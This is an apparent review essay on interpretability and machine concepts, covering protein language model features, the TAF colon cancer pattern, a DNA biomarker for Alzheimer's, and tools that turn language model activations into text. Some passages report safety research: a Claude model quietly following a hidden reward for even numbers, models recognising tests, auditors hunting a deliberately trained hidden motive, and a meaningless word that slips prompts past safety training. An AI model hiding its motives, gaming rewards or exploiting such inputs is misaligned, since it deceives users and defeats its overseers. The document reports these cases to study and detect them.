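By this rule, the recombinase feature finds every domain and scores 1. A feature matched a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5 in both halves of the data.

Under this rule, a feature can score well if it marks only a small part of every domain, but its score falls if it misses some domains entirely. A feature that perfectly detected a quarter of all domains of one type would score below 0.5, like the detector of a single castled formation in chess. A match means only that the feature reliably indicates the domain, so the recombinase feature may detect two important amino acids and nothing else about the enzyme.

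| Highest figures for any layer | Single neurons | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 320 | 10,240 |
| Units that match a concept | 46 | 2,548 |
| Share of units | 14% | 25% |
| Concepts matched | 15 | 143 |

The dictionary has 32 times as many units as the layer has neurons, so the jump from 46 to 2,548 exaggerates the autoencoder's advantage. The rise from 15 concepts to 143 is better evidence, though a larger dictionary also has more chances to match each concept. The matches depend on what ESM-2 learned, because when Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained new autoencoders on the result, no feature matched a biological concept, although hundreds still detected particular kinds of amino acid. Still, two-thirds of the concepts matched no feature, and at least three-quarters of the features in each layer matched no concept.

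### A missing label for a Nudix box

Some of the mismatches were errors in the labels. One feature is active on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern that occurs in a family of enzymes. Of the proteins on which the feature was highly active, only B2GFH1 had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, so it counted as a false positive under the matching rule. But the surrounding region closely resembled the labelled Nudix boxes, and Simon and Zou found a Nudix motif in the protein's entry in InterPro, another database.

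InterPro confirms that the motif is somewhere in the protein, but not that it is at the position the feature marked. InterPro is also a catalogue, not an experiment, so the case shows that Swiss-Prot lacked something biologists had already recorded elsewhere. Simon and Zou found a similar gap for a domain called peptidase S1. A third feature suggested where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. Their evidence for this was labelled binding sites in one protein. They had no second database to confirm the rest, and they say these suggestions still need validation.

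A false positive can also mean that the feature detects something broader than the label. Three features matched the barrel-shaped part of one family of receptors, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The first is specific to that family, while the other two are also active on barrels in other proteins. Adding missing labels for the receptor wouldn't fix the scores of those two, because "beta barrel", the general name for this shape, describes them better.

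Gaps in a catalogue can distort an F1 score in either direction. If curators add missing labels, a feature's precision stays the same or rises, but its recall may fall because the feature may be inactive on some of the newly labelled domains.

### Features with no match

Less than 20% of the features across layers matched a Swiss-Prot concept. To describe the others, Simon and Zou used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose 1,200 features at random, with and without matches, and gave Claude database information about proteins that activated each feature to different degrees. Claude wrote a description of each feature, then used it to predict the feature's highest activation in other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72, and it hardly depended on how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept.

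This test is easier than it sounds. Simon and Zou chose proteins from across the range of activation, which tends to produce higher correlations than a random sample, and they left out features that were strongly active on too few proteins. Claude also received database text about the new proteins, so it could succeed by recognising words such as the name of an enzyme family. A good prediction shows that existing words can roughly identify the right proteins, but it doesn't show which amino acids matter or that the feature corresponds to new biology. One feature described this way detects a hexapeptide beta helix, a structure that biologists have named but Swiss-Prot doesn't label.

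Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, used a test that depends less on words. They compared the features with more than 20 sources of annotations, then checked whether the regions where a feature was active had similar three-dimensional shapes. They found at least 491 missing labels in CATH, a database that classifies protein domains by structure. They also looked at unannotated proteins known only from DNA in environmental samples. In these proteins, 615 of the 10,240 features were consistently active on regions with similar structures. A feature that responded to arbitrary coincidences in the annotated proteins would be unlikely to do this, so these features are good candidates for real structural patterns. The remaining features may still be meaningful, since a pattern in the sequence need not have a distinctive shape.

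A model can also use a feature that isn't important in biology, so use and biological importance need different tests. Simon and Zou tested whether a model used certain features by changing their activations. They had noticed three features that were active on every third amino acid in collagen-like proteins, where glycine recurs at that interval. When they increased these features' activations on one glycine, the model gave a higher probability to glycine three positions later. Increasing the activations of features for glycine in general changed only the prediction at the same position. The model therefore uses the periodic features to continue the pattern, as their activations had suggested.

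Testing whether a feature reflects real biology requires measurements from outside the model. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, by Adams and colleagues (2025), treats predictive features with no known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* shows how laboratory experiments could provide such a test, although the features it studied matched annotations. Mutations that silenced one of these features at more positions also caused a greater loss of protein function in laboratory experiments, which were not used to train the features.

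Agreement with expert catalogues can overstate how much a model represents about cause and effect. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, studied two models trained on gene activity in single cells. Their features agreed well with known pathways and protein interactions. Kendiukhov then tested the features using experiments that turn down individual genes, including 48 that encode transcription factors, proteins that control other genes. Only three of the 48 produced feature responses specific to the genes the factor controls.

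### A tissue pattern from a survival model

Pathologists judge how dangerous a tumour is by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope for an established list of signs, such as how deep the tumour has grown and whether it has invaded blood vessels. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict survival from images of these slices without giving it the list. One network located the tumour, and a second learned from 2,439 patients in Graz, Austria, which images were associated with an early death from the cancer.

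They tested the model on two further groups of patients from Graz, and its AUC for five-year survival was 0.70 in one and 0.69 in the other. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who dies of the cancer within five years than to one who doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5.

Next, they predicted the model's risk scores from nine familiar items, including the depth of the tumour, its spread to lymph nodes and the patient's age. These explained only 18% of the variation. That figure understates how much pathologists' vocabulary could explain, because the nine items left out several known signs, such as small groups of cells breaking away from the tumour's edge. But it was low enough to justify looking for other patterns, which Wulczyn and colleagues did as follows:

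1. They took a separate network, trained on ordinary photographs to judge which images look alike, and computed its activations for 100,000 small patches of tumour tissue.
2. They sorted the patches into 200 clusters with similar activations.
3. For each patient, they calculated what share of the patches fell into each cluster.
4. They fitted a weighted sum of these shares to the survival model's risk scores.

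The 200 clusters explained 73% of the variation in one group of patients and 80% in the other. Ten of them alone explained 57% and 61%. The cluster with the strongest link to high risk showed small groups of poorly or moderately organised tumour cells next to a substantial amount of fat. Wulczyn and colleagues named it the tumour adipose feature, or TAF. Patches with TAF had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 1.03 for invasion of blood or lymph vessels, the highest-scoring of the known signs they tested.

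"Feature" has its medical meaning here, a visible property of tissue. The analysis shows that the survival model's scores rise with the amount of TAF. It doesn't show that the model has a unit for TAF, because the clusters came from the photograph network. This hardly matters for medicine, because TAF can predict survival whether or not the model computes it. On its own, the share of TAF patches predicted survival with an AUC of 0.66 in one group and 0.68 in the other, close to the full model's.

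Pathologists described another of the ten clusters as out-of-focus regions, mostly with low-grade tumour. Its link to lower risk scores was statistically significant in the first group of patients but not in the second. The low-grade tumour may explain the link, but the blur comes from the scan, not the disease. A cluster that helps explain a model's scores can therefore be a medical discovery or merely a result of how a laboratory prepares its slides. Wulczyn and colleagues had also singled out TAF after seeing results from these same patients, so it needed a test on patients from elsewhere.

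### Pathologists learn to recognise TAF

Such a test would be most useful if people could identify TAF themselves. Wulczyn and colleagues showed 50 examples to two pathologists and three researchers who weren't pathologists, much as Schut and colleagues taught chess concepts through solved puzzles. The five then practised on 50 patches with feedback and classified 200 new ones, half of them with TAF. The pathologists agreed with the clustering on 87.0% and 90.5% of the new patches, and the others on 90.0% to 95.5%. The test therefore measured whether people could learn the category, not whether it was worth learning. All five were among the paper's authors.

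L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, then tested TAF at a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists studied examples, practised together on local cases, and independently scored slides from 258 other patients under an ordinary microscope, without knowing which patients had died. They agreed on 72% of cases when using four grades, and on 90% when judging only whether TAF was widespread. The second figure corresponds to a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Earlier studies of vessel invasion, an established sign, reported a kappa of 0.23 to 0.28 on slides with the same standard stain.

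The table gives hazard ratios for death from any cause, adjusted for cancer stage. A ratio of 1.87 means that, at any given time, patients with TAF died at 1.87 times the rate of those without it.

| TAF on the slides | Patients | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | 1 (reference) | |
| In one place | 26 | 0.91 | 0.46–1.78 |
| In several places | 31 | 1.00 | 0.55–1.84 |
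| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 | 1.23–2.85 |

Only widespread TAF predicted a worse outcome. Its hazard ratio was still 1.79 after L'Imperio and colleagues adjusted for age, tumour grade and other known factors. The hazard ratio for death from the cancer was 2.29, but the confidence interval is wide (1.09 to 4.70) because there were only 36 such deaths. The planned main analysis, which combined "several places" with "widespread", found a hazard ratio of 1.55 for death from any cause. L'Imperio and colleagues had assumed a ratio of 2.5, based on earlier data, when they chose the sample size.

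Italian pathologists using microscopes found higher death rates among patients in whom they saw TAF, which would be hard to explain if TAF were a peculiarity of the Graz slides or of the network. This is good evidence that the standard list of signs had a gap, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the result comes from one hospital and two pathologists.

### The same gap, found by people

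Pathologists in Germany had meanwhile described a similar pattern from their own observations. The pattern, which they called SARIFA, requires tumour cells at the tumour's edge to touch fat cells, with no connective tissue or inflammation in between. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, checked how far SARIFA and TAF overlap. Of 175 published TAF patches, 117 (67%) also showed SARIFA, including all 25 closest to the centre of the cluster. None of 125 patches without TAF did. The TAF cluster therefore includes patches without SARIFA but seems to miss very few patches with it.

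SARIFA may be the better definition. Reitsam and colleagues examined 138 tumours without SARIFA, 45 of which had TAF. Survival was not significantly shorter in the patients with TAF, which suggests that direct contact accounts for most of the danger. However, a sample this small could have missed a moderate effect, and overall survival did tend to be shorter with TAF. Still, the boundaries of TAF came from a network that grouped images by visual similarity, and there is no reason to expect those boundaries to be the best ones for medical use.

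There is now much more evidence for direct contact than for TAF. In *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026) combined seven groups of patients, 5,932 people in total, and found a hazard ratio of 1.77 for death from the cancer (confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01). All the studies looked back at past patients, so doctors don't yet know whether using the sign to choose treatments would help anyone.

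The two discoveries support each other because they had different starting points. They also make TAF a poor example of a concept beyond human reach. Pathologists could already see tumour cells beside fat and had words for both, but they didn't routinely record the combination.

A third line of work gives weaker support. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* describes a model trained to predict the cancer's spread to lymph nodes. The model's most important cluster contained fat, inflammation and occasional tumour cells. This cluster resembles TAF, but Reitsam and colleagues found SARIFA in only 11 of 35 sample patches, so the two clusters may not reflect the same process.

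### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, a report by the interpretability company Goodfire, starts with autoencoder features and ends with a test on new patients. It is about Pleiades, a model described in 2025 that processes DNA fragments circulating in blood. A classifier built on the model's activations had learned to detect Alzheimer's disease from blood samples of 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

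Nine autoencoder features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragments. Goodfire had expected the classifier to rely on methylation, chemical marks on DNA that earlier research had linked to Alzheimer's. Cancer researchers already use fragment length for early detection, so a catalogue of human concepts could have included it and scored all nine features as good matches. Those scores would not have shown that the features mattered for Alzheimer's.

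To test the idea without Pleiades, Goodfire built a simple classifier from 11 measurements of fragment length. On 25 people from a separate study, it had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.55 for a similar classifier based on methylation. A classifier combining fragment length, methylation and estimates of which cells the DNA came from reached 0.84. The combined classifier did no better than chance on Parkinson's disease, so it probably wasn't detecting brain disease in general.

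With 25 people, the confidence interval for fragment length (0.56 to 0.95) overlaps widely with the one for methylation (0.29 to 0.79). The result makes it likely that fragment length carries some information about the disease, but not that it is a better signal than methylation. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how researchers collected the data or some other difference between patients and controls, and says tests on larger groups are under way.

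## Describing language models in existing words and in new ones

Biologists can check a label for a protein feature against databases and known structures. Nobody keeps a comparable catalogue of everything a sentence can be about. The autoencoder for a large language model can also have millions of features, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers have a second language model write the labels.

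### Labels written by another model

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents an open-source system for writing and scoring such labels, tested on autoencoders for two openly available models. The usual procedure is:

1. Collect the passages on which a feature is most active.
2. Have a language model write a short description of what they have in common.
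3. Give a language model the description and some new passages, and have it predict where the feature will be active.

The score is the agreement between the predictions and the real activations, and it depends heavily on which passages the test includes. Suppose a feature is active on 50 sentences out of 1,000. The ten strongest activations are all on sentences about trains delayed by snow, while the other 40 include "a novel spoiled by its ending" and "a career ruined by debt". All four descriptions below fit the top ten perfectly.

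| Description | Sentences that fit | Feature active on these | Precision (share of the feature's 50 activations that fit) | Recall (share of the fitting sentences on which it is active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains delayed by snow | 10 | 10 | 10/50 = 0.20 | 10/10 = 1.00 |
| Something goes wrong | 250 | 50 | 50/50 = 1.00 | 50/250 = 0.20 |
| Winter weather | 40 | 10 | 10/50 = 0.20 | 10/40 = 0.25 |
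| One thing spoils another | 50 | 50 | 50/50 = 1.00 | 50/50 = 1.00 |

"Trains delayed by snow" is too narrow and "something goes wrong" is too broad, but both have an F1 score of 0.33. "Winter weather" is wrong everywhere outside the top ten. If the test used only strong activations, all four descriptions would get perfect scores. Adding weaker activations would lower the scores of "trains delayed by snow" and "winter weather", but "something goes wrong" would keep its perfect score until the test included sentences that don't activate the feature.

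Even a fair test measures only how well a phrase fits a pattern of activations, regardless of where the pattern comes from. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionaries scored almost as well as fully trained ones, so a high score is little evidence that a feature is one of the model's own units. A low score is also ambiguous, because the feature may mix unrelated things or may represent a coherent machine concept that no short phrase describes.

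### Turning activations into text

A feature's label has to fit every input on which the feature is active. Other tools describe the activations for a single input. The simplest give these descriptions as tokens, the words and pieces of words that make up a language model's input and output.

Anthropic described an improved tool of this kind, the J++ lens, in October 2026. It is based on Jacobians, which are tables of how much each output of a computation changes when each input changes slightly. The original version, the J-lens, averages Jacobians over many positions in a text to get a single linear map from a layer's activations to tokens. Some positions add a lot of noise to this average, so the J++ lens sorts the activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each, and largely discards the clusters that give poor results. In Anthropic's tests, it was better at revealing the intermediate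 results that a model used in its reasoning. But if no word exists for a concept, a lens that outputs tokens can show it only as loosely related words.

Full sentences can express more. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, using a dataset of activations paired with questions and answers. But according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), such training works only when researchers already know something about what the activations contain.

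Their own method needs no such answers. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives the activations h at one position in a text and writes a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activations as ĥ. Training rewards text that makes the rebuilt activations more accurate, and the score is the share of variation explained:

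FVE = 1 − average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries of the text that came before each position, which was enough for a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The score doesn't require the text to make sense to people, so the two copies could have developed a private code. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the text, shuffled its points and translated it into French before passing it to the reconstructor. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

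The texts explain 60–80% of the variation in what the model represents. The rest may include concepts without words, but it also includes noise, details that don't fit into a few paragraphs, and errors by two imperfectly trained models. The figure therefore doesn't show how much existing language can express. It also doesn't measure insight, since much of the variation may reflect the topic of the input. Of the three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested, Opus 4.6 had the lowest reconstruction scores, but its texts did best on four of five tests of how informative they were.

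Editing the text provides better evidence that it describes something the model uses. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of this line, before the model had written anything further, the verbaliser's text already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions of the text through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the results, and added it to the model's activations:

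h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, but the change worked only about half the time.

Adding a direction for "mouse" might just make the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not the model had been planning a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the instructions to the model included a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's text and added the resulting direction at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit contained no instruction to do so.

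### How far to trust the translations

The verbaliser often invents details. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about specifics, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the texts for neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was not reliable enough for checking individual claims. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

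Readers can catch these errors by looking at the original passage, but they need other evidence to check a claim about what the model was computing. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The verbaliser's texts kept mentioning the foreign language long before the answer began, which led researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which the question had been translated but the answer hadn't. They found such examples in the training data.

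Claims that a model has recognised a test are harder to confirm. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of such recognition in the texts for 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark. It also reports them for 16% of cases in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, even though Claude never mentioned a test in those cases. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations, and the rate on the tests fell when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made them more realistic. The texts therefore probably track something real, but recognising a benchmark's format does not mean that a model behaves differently because of it.

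Anthropic also had automated auditors look for a hidden motivation that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The auditors found it in 12–15% of attempts with the new tool, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools, but they still failed in most attempts. The new tool also requires a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of tokens to describe each activation.

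Anthropic's interpretability team has nevertheless made such work a priority. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift from trying to explain networks completely to research that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Anthropic now runs monitors on its deployed models that are based on tools for translating activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

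### Coining words for machine concepts

All these tools describe a model in existing words. Hewitt and colleagues propose adding new words, partly to stop researchers from reading familiar concepts into a network.

A useful word also has to be general enough to use often and specific enough to be informative. Hewitt and colleagues point out that nobody needs a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, while "thing" conveys very little. They compare the overly specific word to a complete description of a network's computations, and the overly general one to testing only its behaviour. A good new word would fall between the two, and people could combine it with existing words.

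To add a word w to a language model, Hewitt and colleagues give it an embedding, the list of numbers that stands for a token at the model's input. They then collect prompts x that contain the word, each with a preferred response y₁ and a rejected one y₂, and solve

minimise over E(w): average of L(x, y₁, y₂),

where E(w) is the new embedding and the loss L is smaller when the model favours the preferred response. Every other number in the model stays fixed, so a prompt without the new word produces exactly the same behaviour as before.

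In the first experiment, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". Gemma, an open model from Google, never met the requested length when the prompts used "ensure", but met it much more often when they used the new word.

The second experiment was about variety. Hewitt and colleagues had a stronger model write several different answers to each instruction, and they trained the new word so that Gemma would prefer the next answer to a repeat of the previous one. They tested it on a game in which Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Guesses made completely at random find the number within n attempts with probability

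1 − (8/9)ⁿ,

which is 69% for 10 attempts and over 99% for 40. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% even after 100 attempts. The new word made the guesses much more varied and greatly improved the chance of success.

Both words teach a model a human concept. In the third experiment, Hewitt and colleagues instead trained a word for what Gemma itself rates as a good response. They had Gemma score several of its own responses to each instruction, and trained the word on the highest and lowest scoring. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. It refused to give a recipe when asked for one that was "extremely not" good, although the word had never appeared with "not" in training.

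This shows that a new word can combine with old ones, but it is weak evidence that people can learn a machine concept this way. On average, Gemma gave the "extremely good" responses 3.8 out of 5 and the "extremely not good" ones 3.2. Since it tends to give most responses a 4, the gap may come mainly from the "extremely not good" responses being worse than usual. The researchers also learned that Gemma gives higher scores for rich language and lower scores for refusals, which is easy to say in existing words.

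Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, but think a long description would be too cumbersome to use in place of a single word. Without the word "house", people would have to repeat a description of a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat".

In *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, tsogt describes a party game in which players have to convey a secret word, such as "chocolate", using a vocabulary of only 33 words. A few hints are enough because the other players already know what chocolate is. Hints can't pick out a machine concept that people don't already have. A new word gives people a way to refer to the concept and to ask the model for examples, but they still have to learn what it means.

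### Teaching a concept in conversation

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that language models could help people with this learning. In the approach they call agentic interpretability, a model tracks what a person knows and misunderstands over a long conversation and adapts its explanations to help the person understand the model better.

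Their chess example builds on the grandmaster study. A player would talk to a version of AlphaZero built on a language model, rather than study a fixed set of solutions for an hour. If the player understood sacrifices but struggled with complex positional play, the program could introduce a concept under an invented name, "super_chess_37", and design puzzles suited to that player, who could ask questions along the way. The paper is a proposal and does not include a working version of this program.

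A model's explanation of its own concept may be fluent but wrong, because the explanation is another output and need not match the model's internal computation. Kim and colleagues recommend other methods for high-stakes safety work, where a model might be deceptive. They also suggest that researchers could change a model's activations during the conversation and check whether its explanations stay consistent with the effects.

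Evaluation is also difficult. Two people learning the same concept may ask different questions and so have completely different conversations, which makes it hard to repeat an experiment or isolate what helped. Kim and colleagues consider using language models in place of people in some tests, but a model's explanations may be much harder for a person to follow than for another model.

A better test is whether people can predict new cases. After the conversation, they would see unfamiliar inputs and say whether the concept applies to each. Researchers would then compare their answers with the model's activations or its use of the new word. The conversations could differ as long as the final test was the same. A control group would spend equal time looking at examples without explanation. If the control group got 65% right and the conversation group got 80%, the explanations would have added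 15 percentage points.

The test cases also need to distinguish the new concept from the most similar familiar one. For Gemma's concept of a good response, they should include effusive answers that Gemma rates poorly and plain ones that it rates highly. Otherwise, someone who had learned only that Gemma tends to rate effusive answers highly could do well on the test without understanding the rest of the concept.

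### Unnamed, hard to learn and unlearnable

Some concepts might be impossible to teach to people. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls these alien concepts. They belong to M−H, the part of Kim's picture that only the machine represents. They must also matter to the model's computation and be effectively impossible to translate into human terms. A concept that is merely unnamed or new to people isn't alien.

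People can be completely familiar with a concept that has no name. Chess masters have no names for many of the chunks they recognise, and pathologists were familiar with tumour cells beside fat before they named the combination. In such cases people need only a label, and perhaps a reason to pay attention.

How hard a concept is to learn depends on the learner and the teaching. A beginner at chess needs examples, practice and time to learn what a "pin" is, although every strong player knows it.

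An unlearnable concept is harder to describe. Suppose a model classifies texts by adding up 5,000 small details, each with its own weight, and no shorter rule gives the same answers. A person with a computer could apply the rule to any text, but couldn't recognise the category by reading or explain why a text belongs to it. If applying a rule with a computer's help counts as learning a concept, very few concepts are unlearnable, but there may be many if people have to recognise new cases unaided.

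The strong form of the paper's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligence, given enough time, good explanations, and tools for memory and thinking. The weak form claims this only for most of the important behaviour. Both are presented as conjectures, explicitly without arguments, but according to the paper, interpretability can succeed only if the weak form is true.

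Its account of how networks learn does suggest an argument. A network that performs well on new inputs must have found regularities in its training data, and a regularity allows a shorter description. So the concepts behind good performance should have descriptions shorter than a list of all their cases. But the length of a description depends on the vocabulary. A concept may have a short description in terms of a network's other concepts and an enormously long one in terms of ours, just as "pin the knight" is a short description only for someone who knows what a pin is. People would then have to learn the other concepts first, and nobody knows how many steps that would take.

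A recent mathematical result shows that people can follow at least some new ideas from AI models. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture is about how hard it is even to approximate solutions to certain problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on it for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. She could judge this because the proof is written in mathematics that specialists can read. But the proof is an output, so it doesn't show how the model represented the construction internally, or whether the model used concepts that people lack.

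### Do capable systems converge?

If machines and people come to represent the world in similar ways as machines improve, alien concepts should be rare. The best-known version of this idea is the platonic representation hypothesis, that AI models represent the world more similarly as they become more capable. tsogt asserts that the hypothesis is right and concludes that weaker models can interpret stronger ones.

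Hewitt and colleagues discuss the argument that human and machine concepts may be converging. Language models used to struggle to write a coherent paragraph and now write poems, code and emails, so the overlap between their concepts and human ones seems to have grown. If it kept growing, the differences would eventually disappear without anyone coining new words.

Several results from games support some convergence. AlphaZero arrived at roughly the chess piece values in beginners' books without seeing a human game, and probes of Leela's networks produced similar results. Yuan and Søgaard found closely matching features in seven different language models trained on Othello. Solving the same problem seems to lead different systems towards similar solutions.

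But the Othello result compares models with other models. Language models share much of their design and training data, so they could resemble each other but differ from people. A weaker model might then describe a stronger one accurately in terms that people would still misread. AlphaZero's piece values can be compared with people's, but they are among the simplest concepts in chess. A system could share many concepts with grandmasters and still beat them because of one they lack.

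Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen because machines can catch up with people by learning what people already know, but can surpass them only by doing something people can't yet do. This is a good reason to doubt that the overlap will keep growing by itself, but it doesn't show that the additional ability rests on new concepts. That ability could come from calculating further or from weighing familiar concepts better.

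They also point to inputs that change a model's answer for no reason people can see, such as a meaningless word that gets a prompt past the model's safety training. They doubt that people will ever be able to reason about such cases. These failures show that models and people process some inputs differently, but a failure need not involve a concept. The meaningless word may just disrupt a computation that works well on normal text.

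Parts of a model can also look alien because of poor tools or design. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata gives this explanation for InceptionV1, an older image network whose last layer had almost no neurons that researchers could interpret. Cammarata reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same training data and no change in size. The essay is informal, and its measure of success is still whether a person finds a neuron easy to interpret. Cammarata also extends the claim, as a working hypothesis, to most neurons in much larger models. If that holds up, many units in language models that seem alien may be ordinary ones that researchers have not yet learned to interpret.

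## Finding a model's units without a list of human concepts

Cammarata still judges a neuron by whether a person can interpret it. Chase and Simon avoided this by using their chess master's pauses to locate the chunks and looking for names afterwards. Wu, Alaniz and colleagues try something similar with neural networks in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025). They start from the reflection hypothesis, that the activations of a well-trained network mirror the regularities in its training data. If the letters ABCD keep recurring as a group in the data, the network should keep passing through the same series of states. Researchers could then look for units among the patterns that recur in the activations.

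### Three ways to extract a chunk

A chunk in this research is a recurring pattern of activity in some of a network's neurons, not a group of items in the input. Discrete sequence chunking finds such patterns in very small networks:

1. Sort each neuron's values into a few numbered clusters.
2. Write the network's state at each step as a string of cluster numbers, one digit per neuron.
3. Find pairs of strings that often follow one another, and merge each pair into a longer unit.
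4. Rewrite the sequence of states using these units, and repeat.

A 12-neuron network was trained on sequences in which ABCD appeared among many Es. Its state for A was the string 221103343111. B, C and D also had one string each, while E had many, presumably because the network distinguishes Es in different contexts. Some text-compression programs merge frequent pairs in the same way.

Larger networks have too many neurons for this, so Wu and colleagues use population averaging, which requires a label such as "the word here is *cheese*". They average each neuron's activation over all occurrences of the word and keep only the neurons that always stay close to their average. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and their activations on three occurrences of "cheese" are (0.9, 0.2, −1.0), (1.0, 1.5, −1.1) and (1.1, −0.8, −0.9). The first and third neurons stay within 0.1 of their averages of 1.0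 and −1.0, while the second varies widely. The chunk for "cheese" is then the pattern (1.0, −1.0) on the first and third neurons. A new activation belongs to the chunk if it is no further from this pattern than the training examples were.

The third method, unsupervised chunk discovery, needs no labels. It learns a dictionary of patterns D₁ to D_K that maximises

average over activations x of the highest cosine similarity between x and any Dₖ.

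The method matches each activation with a single chunk, whereas a sparse autoencoder represents it as a sum of several features. In the tenth layer of the language model Llama 3, the best match typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Even with the best scaling, one chunk would account for only a quarter (0.5²) of the activation's squared length.

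### Chunks in small and large networks

Wu and colleagues first tested recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry their state forward. In the ABCD network, a table matching each string of cluster numbers to a letter identified the current letter perfectly on new sequences. This test is easy because the network computes each state directly from the current letter. A harder test used the words AB, ABCD and CDAB, so that what follows CD depends on which word CD is in. The trained network had more distinct states than an untrained one, as expected if it had learned to tell the contexts apart.

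To see whether these states affect behaviour, they trained two identical networks on the words ABCD, GHI and JKLMN, and then on a new word, ABCDLMN. In one network, they replaced the state at D with the state that normally follows J and K, so that it would predict L. This network learned to predict the new word better than the other one. Changing only the input had little effect. The state therefore influences the prediction. But the researchers supplied the right continuation at the hardest step, so the result doesn't show that the network can combine old words by itself.

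In Llama 3, population averaging on a passage about cheesecake produced chunks for "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake". These chunks identified the words in a second passage with few errors in any layer, and did better than individual features of a sparse autoencoder. The comparison gave population averaging an advantage, because it used labels to choose a whole group of neurons. The second passage was also about cheesecake, so the test was not demanding. Among the 100 most common English words, the method worked less well for prepositions. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network may represent a preposition differently in different contexts, and that averaging would blur these differences.

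Setting the "cheese" neurons to their average values at one token of a prompt turned Llama's continuation towards cheese. Setting them to zero could keep the word out of the continuation, even after a prompt that would normally lead to it. These chunks can evidently influence the text, but it is harder to say whether they are units, because silencing a large group of neurons may disrupt other things too. Silencing equally large groups of other neurons would help to settle this.

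### Repetition instead of pauses

Discrete sequence chunking is the closest of the three methods to Chase and Simon's. Both divide a sequence into units before anyone names them, so they can find units that have no name. But Chase and Simon could check the boundaries between units against players' glances and the relations between pieces. A network doesn't pause between chunks, so Wu and colleagues can only use repetition. A pattern can recur in the activations just because it recurs in the data, whether or not the network processes it as one unit. However, they can overwrite a chunk and observe the effect, which nobody can do with a chess master's memory.

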